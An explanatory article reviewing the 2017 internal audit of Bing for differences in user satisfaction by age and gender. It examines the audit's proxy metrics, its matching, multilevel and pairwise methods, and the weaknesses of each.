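# The 2017 audit of Bing for differences in user satisfaction by age and gender

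## What the study asked and why raw search metrics mislead

*Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (2017) examined whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, served some groups of users worse than others. Its authors, Rishabh Mehrotra, Ashton Anderson, Fernando Diaz, Amit Sharma, Hanna Wallach and Emine Yilmaz, compared users by age and gender. They found no difference in satisfaction between men and women. Older users seemed slightly more satisfied than younger ones, but the authors suspected that this difference was not real. Much of the paper is about how to detect such differences. Search companies cannot ask every user whether a search went well, so they infer it from clicks and timings, but people of different ages may click and read differently even when they are equally satisfied. The authors proposed three methods to address this: comparing near-identical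 searches, adjusting for the difficulty of queries, and judging pairs of searches against each other.

The paper appeared in the industry track of WWW 2017, the World Wide Web Conference in Perth, and in the companion volume of the proceedings. Anderson, Sharma and Wallach worked at Microsoft Research. Mehrotra and Diaz did their work on it there too, although the paper lists them under University College London and Spotify. The audit was therefore largely Microsoft's study of its own search engine.

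"Differential satisfaction" means that a service meets the needs of some groups of users better than others. Mehrotra and colleagues gave several reasons for search companies to care about it. They compared search engines to libraries, which should give people equal access to information regardless of age or gender. They also thought equal access was good for business because it helps a search engine attract a large and varied audience, and they noted that journalists and civil-rights enforcers had begun to scrutinize automated services that seemed unfair.

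The study is an internal audit, which means it reviews a service using the provider's own data. An external audit relies on what outsiders can get, for instance by sending test requests to a system or creating artificial users and watching how it treats them. Microsoft's researchers had the searches and clicks of millions of real people, along with the age and gender on their accounts, but they could not observe whether those people were satisfied. The researchers write that earlier audits, both internal and external, had assumed that auditors could directly observe how well a system works, as they can with the accuracy of a classifier when the right answers are known.

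### How search engines infer satisfaction

Wallach, who also worked on the audit, later described the general problem in *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021). Researchers can only infer satisfaction from observable proxies, as with socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness, and the errors in a proxy can vary with demographic factors. The paper's simplest example is height. Both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more, so comparing the sexes using those profiles would give the wrong height gap.

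The audit used four stand-ins for satisfaction, all computed from search logs.

*Graded utility* is a model's estimate of a searcher's satisfaction, on a scale from -1 to 1, based on the outcome of the search and the effort it took. Jiang, Hassan Awadallah and colleagues developed the idea in *Understanding and Predicting Graded Search Satisfaction*, for which crowd workers rated 476 search sessions from Bing's logs. Their satisfaction ratings correlated only weakly with the total quality of the results (0.27) or the number of queries (-0.24), but strongly with quality per query (0.77). The workers were judging other people's searches, and the same workers rated both satisfaction and result quality, which may have inflated the last correlation.

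*Reformulation rate* is the share of queries that the user follows with a reworded query, and here a higher rate means less satisfaction. In *Beyond Clicks*, Hassan, Shi and colleagues (2013) explain why a second query can be more informative than a click. In their example, someone searched for "greenfield, mn accident", clicked a result, stayed on it for 36 seconds, and then typed a longer query about a woman's death in a fatal accident there. The first page described an accident from 2010, but the person almost certainly wanted one from the day before. Judged by the click alone, the first search looks successful. Hassan and colleagues propose a simple rule that a similar query within about five minutes implies dissatisfaction, and they also show where it fails. Someone looking up the heights of several celebrities types many similar queries in quick succession, and may be satisfied with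 the answer at the top of each page.

*Page click count* is the number of clicks a user makes on a results page. It reflects engagement, but people also click a lot when they cannot find what they want. To address this, *successful click count* includes only clicked results on which the user stays longer than 30 seconds. This threshold for dwell time, the time a user spends on a page after clicking, had been a convention in search research for years. Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014) found it crude in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*. Human judges in their study marked a 55-second visit to a difficult page about abdominal aortic aneurysm as unsatisfied, and a 19-second visit to an easy page on what to serve with chicken parm as satisfied. The time a satisfied reader needs depends on a page's topic, length and difficulty.

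Hassan and White (2013), in *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction*, found that satisfied searchers behave differently from one another, and that models fitted to individuals or to groups of similar searchers predicted satisfaction better than one model for everybody. If such differences are random across the population, they have little effect on a comparison of large groups, but differences that correlate with age can distort an audit by age.

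### How comparing averages goes wrong

Mehrotra and colleagues illustrate the pitfalls with an imaginary search engine on which people in their twenties make 80% of the searches and people over fifty make 10%. The older users search more often for "retirement planning". In their conference slides, the researchers add some numbers to the example.

Suppose that average satisfaction with the results for "retirement planning" is 0.7 among young users and 0.2 among old users. If the two groups' shares of these searches match their shares of all traffic (0.8 and 0.1), the average across both is (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.9, or about 0.64. An engineer who saw only this average would conclude that the results were fairly good, even though they were poor for the people who most needed them. The same query can produce this gap because a young person may want advice on starting a pension and an older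 person may want advice on drawing one. The problem would be even harder to see in an average over all queries.

Breaking the figures down by age solves that problem but reveals another. Suppose now that both groups are equally satisfied with each query, at 0.7 for "retirement planning" and 0.9 for "facebook", but that retirement queries make up 40% of the older group's searches and 10% of the younger group's, with "facebook" making up the rest. (These shares are invented for illustration.) The older group then averages 0.82 and the younger 0.88. Comparing the groups one query at a time would show no gap, yet the older users get worse results overall because they search more often for things the engine handles poorly.

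How to interpret the 0.06 depends on the question. In this example, query mix is a mediator, a factor through which group membership leads to a real difference in satisfaction. A confounder is related to both the group and the metric, and can create a gap in the metric where satisfaction does not differ. Mehrotra and colleagues treat differences in queries as confounding. That suits the question of whether Bing treats two people differently when they make the same search, but is less suited to whether it serves young and old users equally well over a week of searching.

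Reading speed is a confounder. A fast reader might abandon a useless page after 20 seconds and a slow reader after 35 (these figures are also invented), and the 30-second rule would count the slow reader's visit as a successful click. If older people read more slowly, their successful click count will be too high, and so will their graded utility, which also depends on dwell-time thresholds. Mehrotra and colleagues reversed the direction of this effect in an earlier version of the paper, still online, where a metric based on dwell time is higher for younger users. The published version corrects the error.

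In the language of psychological testing, the 30-second rule here lacks *measurement invariance*, the property that equally satisfied people score the same on a metric whatever their group. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, apply the term to search: two users with the same experience of having their need met may respond to the system differently, so that clicks or session length measure satisfaction differently for each. Survey researchers meet the same problem when they compare values or attitudes between countries, as Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, describe. A simple model shows why it is so stubborn. Write *m* for a group's average score on a metric, *s* for its true average satisfaction and *b* for the average error that the metric makes with that group. Then

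$$m_{\text{old}} - m_{\text{young}} = (s_{\text{old}} - s_{\text{young}}) + (b_{\text{old}} - b_{\text{young}})$$

The logs supply only the left-hand side. More data makes that side more precise but doesn't separate its two parts, so an estimate from a huge sample can have tiny error bars and still be wrong.

The evidence that older people read web pages more slowly is less clear than the example suggests. Mehrotra and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that found no substantial difference in reading times between older and younger people, and other work that did find differences when relevant text was mixed with irrelevant text. A typical web page, with its menus and advertisements, is more like the mixed text. But both studies date from 1991, before web search engines existed, so neither measured how long a satisfied 60-year-old stays on a search result.

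### The Bing data

The researchers analysed two weeks of logs from February 2016 for a random subset of Bing's desktop and laptop users in the English-speaking US market. They removed automated traffic and any query the user had not typed by hand. They restricted the data in these ways so that differences in device, language, country or input method would not be mistaken for differences between groups. They also assigned each query a topic, using the subject categories of the Open Directory Project, a large hand-built catalogue of websites.

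The audit used the age and gender that users gave when registering their accounts, with gender recorded only as male or female. The researchers dropped everyone over 74 and sorted the rest into four age groups. Under-18s made up less than 1% of users, 18–34s 13%, 35–54s 41% and 55–74s 45%. About 51% of users were male. After all filtering, the data contained 32 million impressions, each a single showing of a results page to one user in response to a query. These covered 16 million distinct queries, 4 million users and 17 million sessions.

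As one filter, the researchers predicted each user's age and gender from their search history and discarded anyone whose prediction did not match what they had stated. They followed the approach of Bi, Shokouhi and colleagues (2013) in *Inferring the Demographics of Search Users*, who trained a model on the Facebook pages that people of known age and gender liked, then applied it to the topics of Bing users' queries. Films, games, toys and software were among the most useful topics for telling ages apart. Given one user from a group and one from outside it, the model rated the group member as more likely to belong about 74% of the time for age and 80% for gender, where guessing would give 50%.

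A mismatch can mean that a user lied about their age, or that a truthful 60-year-old likes video games. Removing users who lied makes the groups more accurate, but the filter removes both kinds. The remaining users therefore search more like the stereotype of their age and gender than users overall do. This probably exaggerates the differences in what the groups search for, and it may also exaggerate the gaps in the metrics. The paper does not report how many users the filter removed.

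There is a hint that many of the people left out were young. In the sample of signed-in US Bing users that Bi and colleagues collected in October 2012, 35% were between 19 and 34 and only 24% were 50 or older. In the audit's sample, only 13% were between 18 and 34, while those between 55 and 74 alone made up 45%. The comparison is loose because the samples were taken more than three years apart, the audit left out phones, and Bi and colleagues caution that their figures do not represent Bing's users in general. Still, the difference is large, and a predictor that was worse at recognising young people would produce a similar one.

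### The raw gaps

Before applying any of their methods, Mehrotra and colleagues compared the groups and found that older and younger users searched for quite different things. Navigational queries, meant to reach a particular website such as Facebook, made up 30% of older users' queries and 13% of younger users'. Tail queries, the 30% with the least search traffic, made up 30% of older users' queries and 39% of younger users'. The talk slides list "periodic table" and "graphing calculator" among the queries most typical of users under 20, and "social security benefits" among those most typical of users between 50 and 70. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of how far apart the groups' queries were, rose steadily with the difference in age, from 0.0385 between the youngest group and the next to 0.0480 between the youngest and the oldest.

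Navigational queries are easy to answer and rare queries tend to be hard, so on this evidence alone one would expect older users to do better. They did better on all four metrics: they reformulated less, clicked more, made more successful clicks and had higher graded utility. Slow reading cannot be the whole explanation, because page click count does not depend on dwell time and was also higher for older users.

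The size of the gap is harder to determine. For each group, the researchers averaged a metric over the impressions of each query and then over queries, so that "facebook" would not dominate the result. But this gives a query typed once the same weight as "facebook", and most queries must have been rare, since the 32 million impressions were spread over 16 million distinct queries. The researchers then rescaled the results by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest. On the rescaled successful click count, the youngest group scores 0 and the oldest 0.31.

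The researchers call such differences quite large, but the rescaled numbers cannot support that. The teenagers' score of 0 means only that they had the lowest value in the comparison, not that they never made a successful click. The oldest users' score of 0.31 would put them about a third of a click per search ahead if the original values ranged over one click, but only 0.03 of a click ahead, too little for anyone to notice, if the values ranged over a tenth of a click. The paper does not give the range. It is also unclear what scored 1, since the oldest users had the best results of any age group and scored only 0.31. Presumably the researchers put these figures on the same scale as those from their matched searches, which had much better results.

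The raw metrics showed no visible gap between men and women. That is slightly surprising, because women made more navigational queries (28% against 26%) and men made slightly more tail queries, which should have put men a little behind. The authors found the result reassuring but did not take it as proof of equal satisfaction, since differences in queries or habits could offset a real difference in satisfaction.

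## Comparing matched searches and adjusting for query difficulty

The simplest explanation for the raw gap between age groups is that younger people search for harder things. Mehrotra and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. Context matching compares the groups only on near-identical searches, which requires discarding most of the data. The multilevel model keeps searches of every kind and adjusts for the topic and difficulty of each query. The age gap almost vanished among the matched searches but appeared again in the multilevel model.

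### Matching the searches

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences often use matching when they cannot run an experiment. To learn from hospital records whether a drug works, they might compare each patient who took it with one of the same age and condition who did not. The audit matched searches instead of people. If two people have the same need, type the same query and see the same results, a difference in their scores cannot come from the need, the query or the results.

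The researchers first kept only navigational queries, which are less ambiguous than others. They then dropped any with fewer than ten impressions from any demographic group.

Next they tried to match the users' intent. For each query, they found the result that attracted the most final successful clicks, meaning clicks that ended the query and led to a stay of more than 30 seconds. They kept an impression only if its final successful click was on that result. Finally, they required the first eight results to be the same, so that everyone had the same options.

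The intent filter is cruder than the method the researchers based it on. In *Inferring Query Intent from Reformulations and Clicks*, Radlinski, Szummer and Craswell (2010) tried to find all the common meanings of a query, including those that the results page misses. Someone who types "ai" may want artificial intelligence or *American Idol*, or may have mistyped "aim", a messaging program. A person who meant "aim" may find nothing worth clicking, so Radlinski and colleagues also looked at what people typed next. They collected the most common reformulations of each query, kept those that led to clicks on similar pages, and grouped them into intents. The audit used only the clicks, so it keeps people who wanted the most popular result and got it but loses those whose need the page did not meet.

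The four filters left 1.2 million impressions (about 4% of the total), 617,000 users (about 15%) and 19,000 distinct queries (about 0.1%). In their slides, Mehrotra and colleagues ask "Did we control for too much?" and put the loss at over 60% of the data, which understates it by all three counts.

The comparison by age probably rests on even less data. Under-18s made up less than 1% of the 4 million users, or fewer than 40,000 people. If they searched about as often as everyone else, they produced at most 320,000 impressions. If 13% of those were navigational, as for younger users generally, there were at most about 42,000 navigational impressions, enough for ten each on 4,200 queries. Yet 19,000 queries passed the filters. Most likely, the researchers matched separately for age and for gender, and most of the 19,000 queries qualified only for the comparison of men with women.

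Among the matched searches, scores varied much less between age groups than in the full data, and men and women still scored about the same. Every group also scored much better than in the full data. The researchers attribute this improvement to the popularity of the matched queries, since search engines usually handle popular queries well. The intent filter must also explain some of the improvement, because every impression that passed it includes at least one successful click.

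### What the vanishing gap means

Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that the raw age gap was unlikely to reflect real differences in satisfaction. If Bing systematically underserved younger users, they argued, the matched searches should show the same trend. They were also reasonably confident that men and women were equally satisfied, because they thought it very unlikely that anything could have cancelled out a real difference among such similar searches.

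In the argument about age, query difficulty is a confounder. Ekstrand and colleagues, including Fernando Diaz, who also co-wrote the audit, treat it as a mediator. In their view, younger users are less satisfied because they issue queries that are harder for Bing to satisfy. Holding the queries fixed makes the gap disappear, as in the retirement-planning example, but that only shows that the gap comes from differences in the queries.

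Epidemiologists call this kind of mistake overadjustment bias. *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) defines it as controlling for an intermediate variable, one through which a cause produces its effect. For example, a study of whether smoking shortens lives would make this mistake if it compared smokers only with non-smokers whose lungs were equally healthy.

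What people search for may also depend on how well a service has worked for them in the past. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, found this problem in systems that recommend music and films. How much a person had used a service best predicted the quality of their recommendations, and usage varied with age. On the music site Last.fm, 24% of listeners aged 34 or over fell into the lowest of seven usage bands, against 11% of those aged 18 or under. Low use could explain poor recommendations, because the system has less to learn from, but Neophytou and colleagues point out that poor recommendations could also explain low use. Similarly, if young people have learnt that Bing is bad at certain questions and now search for the answers elsewhere, those questions are missing from its logs, and no adjustment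 to the remaining queries will recover them.

However, the matched searches do not establish Ekstrand and colleagues' view that harder queries mostly explain the gap. Establishing that would require the gap to vanish when people of different ages type the same hard query, and context matching looked almost entirely at easy ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that older and younger users both succeed in 95% of popular navigational searches, but that older users succeed in 60% of searches for a given rare query and younger users in 50%. Matching would keep the popular searches and show no gap, even though Bing would be serving younger people worse on identical rare queries.

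Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that matching may hide inequity if it arises mainly in queries that researchers cannot match. Mehrotra and colleagues had already argued that it is often reasonable to focus on popular queries, especially if these account for most impressions. In Bing's logs, however, popular ("head") queries made up only about 17% of searches by men and by women, and the matched searches were a much smaller share.

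Another drawback of the intent filter is that it removes failed searches. Suppose 100 older and 100 younger people type the same query, and 90 of the older people but only 60 of the younger people find the site they want and stay on it. The filter keeps only those 90 and 60, whose average scores may be identical. It discards the other 10 and 40, whose searches would show poor service most clearly. The requirement of identical results has a similar effect, because if Bing gave one group a worse results page for the same query, the audit would never compare the two pages.

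Context matching is better as a test of the metrics. Among people who made the same search and chose the same result, age made little difference to the scores, so it probably doesn't distort the metrics much on searches of this kind. But someone looking for Facebook usually clicks only once, so reading speed can have little effect on the scores.

### The multilevel model

The multilevel model brings back the searches that context matching leaves out. It is a regression that predicts a metric from the difficulty of the query, with a separate line for each combination of age group, gender and topic:

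$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i] = f^{-1}(\alpha_{a_i g_i t_i} + \beta_{a_i g_i t_i} X_i)$$

Here $Y_i$ is the value of the metric for impression $i$, and $X_i$ is the difficulty of the query, from 0 to 1. The intercept $\alpha$ and the slope $\beta$ depend on the user's age group $a$ and gender $g$ and on the query's topic $t$. The link function $f$ keeps predictions within the range the metric allows. For graded utility, the researchers used a Gaussian model with an identity link, which leaves the prediction unchanged. For reformulation rate, they used a binomial model with a logit link, which keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. The two click counts are whole numbers that cannot be negative, so they used a Poisson model with a logarithmic link, which keeps the expected count above zero.

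With four age groups and two genders, every topic has eight lines, some based on very little data. The researchers fitted the model to a random sample of 1.4 million impressions. If under-18s contributed less than 1% of these, they supplied fewer than 14,000, spread across both genders and every topic. Lines fitted separately to such small groups would be erratic. The second level of the model therefore builds each intercept from an overall value plus adjustments for the age group, the gender, the topic and the particular combination of the three, and builds each slope in the same way.

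The model also assumes that the adjustments come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. In effect, it treats a group as average until the data show otherwise. In the simplest case, where a group has $n$ observations, a single observation has variance $\sigma^2$ and the adjustments have variance $\tau^2$, the estimate is the group's apparent difference from the average multiplied by

$$\frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

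If $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is 100, the estimate retains a fifth of the apparent difference for a group with 25 observations and 99% for a group with 10,000. This shrinkage guards against reading too much into a few teenagers' searches, but it also tends to understate real differences in small groups.

A small example with invented coefficients shows how the parts fit together. Take successful click count for one topic, with an overall intercept of -0.15 and an overall slope of -0.70. Let older users' adjustments be +0.05 to the intercept and +0.10 to the slope, let younger users' be -0.05 and -0.10, and set the rest to zero. Older users then have the line $-0.10 - 0.60X$ and younger users $-0.20 - 0.80X$. Undoing the logarithm gives the expected number of successful clicks:

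| Difficulty | Older users | Younger users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

(The gaps come from unrounded values.) If both groups had the same slope of -0.70, the gap would instead shrink from 0.08 to 0.05 as queries got harder, because the logarithmic link would keep the ratio between the groups constant while both counts fell. In this model, a gap that widens on hard queries means that difficulty reduces successful clicks by a larger proportion for younger users than for older users.

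### Whether the difficulty measure is neutral

Most ways of estimating a query's difficulty rely on reformulations or dwell time, which may themselves vary with age. To avoid this, Mehrotra and colleagues ranked each group's queries by average graded utility, then averaged each query's percentile across groups. For example, a query that is harder than 80%, 60%, 60% and 40% of the queries on four groups' lists has a difficulty of 0.60.

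They describe this measure as uncorrelated with the demographics of the people who issued the query. Ranking removes a distortion that is the same for every search in a group. If slow reading added 0.1 to the graded utility of every search by an older user, the order of older users' queries would not change. But slow reading should add more for a long article than for a login page, so queries that lead to articles would look too easy on the older group's list. Averaging across groups would reduce this error but not remove it.

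Graded utility is itself a behavioural metric. Jiang and colleagues predicted satisfaction from features such as the time people spent on clicked pages, the number of queries they made and the similarity between successive queries. Their predictions correlated at 0.43 with the average of three judges' ratings, compared with 0.69 for a single judge. They left out single-query sessions to exclude navigational and simple informational tasks, so their results are weak evidence that graded utility works for the many such searches in the audit.

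Rare queries raise a more serious problem. Most of the distinct queries in the logs were so rare that they must have come from a single group. Such a query has only one percentile to average, and that percentile measures its difficulty relative to the same group's other queries. Suppose that the queries typed only by younger people have utilities spread evenly from -0.4 to 0.4, and those typed only by older people from -0.2 to 0.6, only because the younger people's queries are harder. The middle query in each group would get a difficulty of 0.5, but its utility would be 0 for the younger group and 0.2 for the older. The model would then find an age gap of 0.2 between queries of supposedly equal difficulty. The researchers do not explain how they dealt with queries from only one group. If they used the single percentile, some of the age effect in their results could be due to differences in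 query difficulty.

The method is also partly circular when the metric is graded utility, because query difficulty and satisfaction both come from the same scores. For a query that appears only once, the model would be predicting a score from that score's own rank.

### Why the age gap returned

The researchers fitted the model separately for each metric. Satisfaction varied by topic and fell as queries became harder. Gender again had little effect, but age affected all four metrics. To show the effect of age, the researchers predicted each metric for male users at different levels of difficulty. Older users had slightly higher graded utility and page click counts on the hardest queries, the only ones plotted for those two metrics. They also had slightly higher successful click counts on the easiest and hardest queries, with a larger gap on the hardest. Mehrotra and colleagues' plots cover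 three unnamed topics and have no numbers on the vertical axis, so readers cannot tell how large these differences are.

These results are consistent with those from context matching, because the two methods cover different searches. The sample for the model was about the same size as the matched data, but it was random, so it included rare queries, informational queries and searches that failed. If age matters mainly on hard queries, context matching would miss the effect because it was restricted to easy ones. Bing may really serve younger people worse on hard queries. It has plenty of clicks to learn from on popular queries, but on rare ones it may have learnt mainly from older people, who made up most of the users in the audit.

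Differences in intent could produce the same gap, since only context matching controls for them. Radlinski and colleagues illustrate their method with the query "house", which could mean building plans or the television series *House*. If older people tended to want the plans and younger people the series, the model would assign their searches the same topic and difficulty, even if Bing's results suited one meaning much better. The two groups would still differ in satisfaction, but they would have been looking for different things.

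Reading speed is another possible cause. On a hard query, people may open several pages before they find an answer, and a slow reader is more likely to spend over 30 seconds on a useless page, which is then recorded as a successful click. That would widen the gap on hard queries even if everyone were equally satisfied. Reading speed would not explain the older users' higher page click counts, but extra clicks on hard queries may mean that users are struggling.

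Mehrotra and colleagues therefore declined to conclude from the model that older users were more satisfied. They could have narrowed down the explanations by fitting the model to navigational queries alone, or by repeating the matching without requiring a successful click, but they do not report doing either.

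## Estimating which of two searches satisfied its user more

Context matching and the multilevel model both estimate each group's satisfaction and then compare the estimates. Mehrotra and colleagues needed only the difference, and absolute satisfaction is hard to estimate, so their third method estimates the difference directly. It pairs impressions of the same query by people from different groups, estimates which person in each pair was more satisfied, and models how often that person comes from each group. Older users again came out slightly more satisfied, both on Bing and on a competing search engine.

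Paired comparisons have worked well in search research. *Evaluating Search Engine Relevance With Click-Based Metrics* reports tests of eight absolute measures, including clicks and reformulations, on a working search engine for scientific papers. None of the eight reliably reflected the quality of the results, and paired tests did much better. In the paired tests, each searcher saw the results of two ranking methods mixed into one list, and the researchers compared the clicks that each method's results attracted. Someone who clicks a lot will do so for both methods, so the habit cancels out. In the audit, however, the two impressions come from two different people. Pairing them holds the query fixed but does not remove differences in how the two people click, read or reword their queries.

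### The labelling rules

For Bing, the researchers labelled each pair by going through four rules in order and stopping at the first that applied:

1. If only one user reworded the query, the other user was more satisfied.
2. If their graded utilities differ by more than 0.4, the user with the higher one was more satisfied.
3. If their successful click counts differ by more than 2, the user with the higher one was more satisfied.
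4. If one user is ahead by more than 0.2 in graded utility and by more than 1 in successful clicks, that user was more satisfied.

If no rule applies, the pair gets no label. Reformulation comes first because the researchers considered it a strong sign of dissatisfaction.

Suppose Ann and Bob both search for "remove wax from carpet". Ann clicks nothing and leaves, with a graded utility of 0.1. Bob reads three pages, with a graded utility of 0.7, and then searches for "remove red wax from wool carpet". The first rule labels Ann as more satisfied, although Bob scores much higher on every other measure.

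Now suppose that neither Carol nor Dan rewords the query. Carol has a graded utility of 0.6 and three successful clicks, while Dan has a graded utility of 0.3 and one successful click. The utility gap of 0.3 is too small for the second rule, and the gap of two clicks is too small for the third, which requires more than two. But both gaps are large enough for the fourth rule, so Carol is labeled as more satisfied. If Dan had made two successful clicks, the pair would have no label.

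### Where the thresholds come from

The researchers wanted labels that were usually right, even if many pairs went unlabeled. They used the multilevel model to find an upper bound, δ, on how much demographic factors affected each metric, and set the threshold at *k*δ, with *k* = 2.5. They argued that a difference that large was likely to reflect a real difference in satisfaction.

Working backwards from the thresholds gives a rare indication of how large the effects in the multilevel model were. A threshold of 0.4 implies a δ of 0.16 for graded utility, and a threshold of 2 implies a δ of 0.8 successful clicks. These are conservative bounds, perhaps rounded, so the actual effects may have been smaller. The fourth rule halves both thresholds, on the grounds that two differences in the same direction are more convincing than one.

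The thresholds do not remove the effect of habits from the comparison of groups. Suppose that older and younger users are equally satisfied and that graded utility follows a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose also that slow reading adds 0.035, less than a quarter of δ, to every older user's score. The older user would then have the higher score in about 53% of random pairs, and in about 56% of pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.4. The threshold would make the false gap larger because a small shift in a bell curve changes its tails proportionally more than its centre. Each label may be more reliable with the threshold, but the remaining errors would still favour older users.

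The reformulation rule has no margin, because a user either rewords a query or doesn't. A group that rewords more often out of habit would therefore count as less satisfied. Suppose that, only because of habit, 24% of younger users and 20% of older users reword a given query. Among the pairs in which exactly one user rewords, the rule would label the older user more satisfied about 56% of the time.

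There is some evidence of such a habit. *The Age-related Differences in Web Information Search Process* (Xing, Yuan and Vizer, 2020) reviewed studies comparing older and younger searchers. Older adults issued fewer queries and were less likely to add or remove words during a search, yet they found fewer correct answers. They also had more trouble recovering from a failed search by rewording it. Under the first rule, an older person who gives up counts as more satisfied than a younger person who tries again. Mehrotra and colleagues do not report how many labels came from this rule, but the rule could have produced much of the age gap on Bing.

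### The model and its sample

The labels go into a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that one user was more satisfied than the other:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + A_i + A_j + G_i + G_j + C_{ij}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the user in impression $i$ was more satisfied than the user in impression $j$. The model adds a baseline $\mu$, terms for each user's age ($A$) and gender ($G$), and an interaction term $C$ for the combination of the two ages and two genders. The total is the logarithm of the odds, so a total of 0 means an even chance and a total of 0.24 means a probability of 0.56. The model needs no terms for topic or difficulty because both users typed the same query. Like the multilevel model, it does not control for intent.

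A model of contests normally subtracts one competitor's strength from the other's, but this equation adds the two users' age terms. If both terms use the same coefficients, swapping the users does not change the sum, so only the interaction term can capture older users being more satisfied than younger ones. The researchers may have fitted separate coefficients for the first and second user, but they do not say so.

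The audit used only queries with at least ten impressions and with users from at least three demographic groups, which again excluded the rarest queries. It drew a random 10% of the eligible queries, or about 62,000. That implies about 620,000 were eligible, many more than the 19,000 in context matching but still only about 4% of the distinct queries in the logs.

Mehrotra and colleagues write that they drew 10,000 pairs for each query and 2.7 billion in total, but 10,000 pairs for each of 62,000 queries is only 620 million. Either figure would involve a lot of repetition, because ten impressions can form only 45 different pairs, and a query needs at least 142 impressions to form 10,000. The reported standard errors of 0.001 to 0.004 understate the uncertainty if the researchers treated every pair as independent when calculating them.

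### The results for Bing

The researchers reported that gender had little effect, so they kept the first user a man and the second a woman and varied their ages. The table gives the probability that the man was more satisfied.

| Man's age | Woman under 18 | Woman 18–34 | Woman 35–54 | Woman 55–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 18–34 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
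| 35–54 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 55–74 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

A user in the oldest group has an estimated 0.56 probability of being more satisfied with their search than a user in the youngest group. For a user aged 35–54, the probability is 0.54. The users' sexes make little difference. For example, the probability that a woman aged 55–74 is more satisfied than a boy under 18 is also 0.56.

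The table seems to show a split at age 35, although Mehrotra and colleagues describe the gap as growing with the difference in age. The two groups above that age tie with each other, and both come out more satisfied than the two younger groups by similar amounts. The under-18s come out at least as satisfied as the 18–34s. A steady decline with age in reading speed or willingness to reword queries would not obviously produce this pattern, and neither would a problem specific to teenagers.

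The probability of 0.56 applies only to pairs that received a label. If, hypothetically, 30% of pairs had one, the older user would be labeled more satisfied in about 17% of all pairs and the younger user in about 13%. The researchers do not report the actual percentage for Bing, so readers cannot convert 0.56 into a share of all pairs.

Among users aged 55–74, the man is more satisfied than the woman with an estimated probability of 0.54, which fits poorly with the claim that gender had little effect. This advantage is as large as that of the 35–54 group over the youngest. It also conflicts with the rest of the table, where men aged 55–74 tie with women aged 35–54, who tie with men of their own age, who tie with women aged 55–74. If each group had a single level of satisfaction, the oldest men and women should tie as well. Each comparison may draw on different queries, which could explain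 some of the inconsistency. The model may also have had no same-age pairs to learn from, since the researchers fitted it to pairs from "different demographic groups" without specifying whether a man and a woman of the same age counted as different groups.

### The audit of a competitor

The researchers then applied the pairwise method to an unnamed search engine that they call a leading competitor to Bing. Their data covered one week in November 2011 (two weeks, according to the talk slides) and came from Comscore, an internet analytics company that records the searches of a panel of volunteers.

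These data lacked the detail needed for the other metrics, so the researchers used page click count alone. They counted the user who clicked more results as more satisfied if the difference was greater than two. The researchers do not explain how they chose this threshold. They could not have derived it exactly as they did for Bing, because the multilevel model's measure of difficulty requires graded utility.

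They fitted the model to 1.2 million labelled pairs. The probability that a user in the oldest group was more satisfied than one in the youngest was 0.53, and for a user aged 35–54 compared with one in the youngest group it was 0.55. They write that gender again had little effect. Among the oldest users, though, men were again more likely to be the more satisfied, with a probability of 0.54.

It is doubtful that a rule based only on clicks measures satisfaction. In *Struggling or Exploring?*, Hassan, White and colleagues (2014) studied long search sessions on Bing and found that people click a lot both when they are enjoying a topic and when they are stuck. One person exploring career advice opened articles on several aspects of it. Another made four queries and five clicks trying to find out whether tax software would work for more than one year. They also cite an earlier study in which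 clicking four or more results for a query was a sign of dissatisfaction. Because clicks are whole numbers, the audit's rule requires a lead of at least three. If the other user clicked at all, the supposedly more satisfied user must therefore have clicked at least four times, which was a sign of dissatisfaction in the earlier study.

The competitor's results might therefore mean that older users had to work harder. They could also reflect a habit of clicking more, although older adults opened fewer search results in the experiments that Xing and colleagues reviewed. As with Bing's page click counts, reading speed cannot directly explain the competitor's results.

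### The inference from two engines

Bing and a competitor were developed independently but showed the same trend, so Mehrotra and colleagues hypothesized that it probably came from differences between the age groups that their models had missed, not from real differences in satisfaction. A fault peculiar to Bing would not show up on the other engine, but older people would look more satisfied on both if they click more and reword their queries less wherever they search.

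This is a reasonable argument against a fault specific to Bing, but both engines could serve younger people worse. They search the same web, and both could do poorly when younger and older people mean different things by the same query. There is direct evidence that the engines share a weakness in serving children. *Readability and word complexity of SERPs snippets and web pages* examined results for 150 queries by middle-school children on Google and Bing, and found that the text summaries on both engines' results pages poorly matched the reading level of children in grades 6 to 8. In *An Empirical Analysis of Search Engines' Response to Web Search Queries*, Anuyah, Milton and colleagues (2019) tested popular and child-oriented search engines on classroom queries and found limitations in both types. But reading level is unlikely to explain why people aged 18 to 34 also did worse.

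The engines may not have been fully independent either. The competitor was probably Google, because Comscore (2011) put Google's share of US searches that November at 65.4%, compared with 15.1% for Yahoo and 15.0% for Microsoft. If it was Yahoo, the comparison is nearly worthless, because Microsoft's technology already powered Yahoo's US searches, as Mintz (2011) reported in *Google accuses Microsoft's Bing of 'cheating, copying' search results*.

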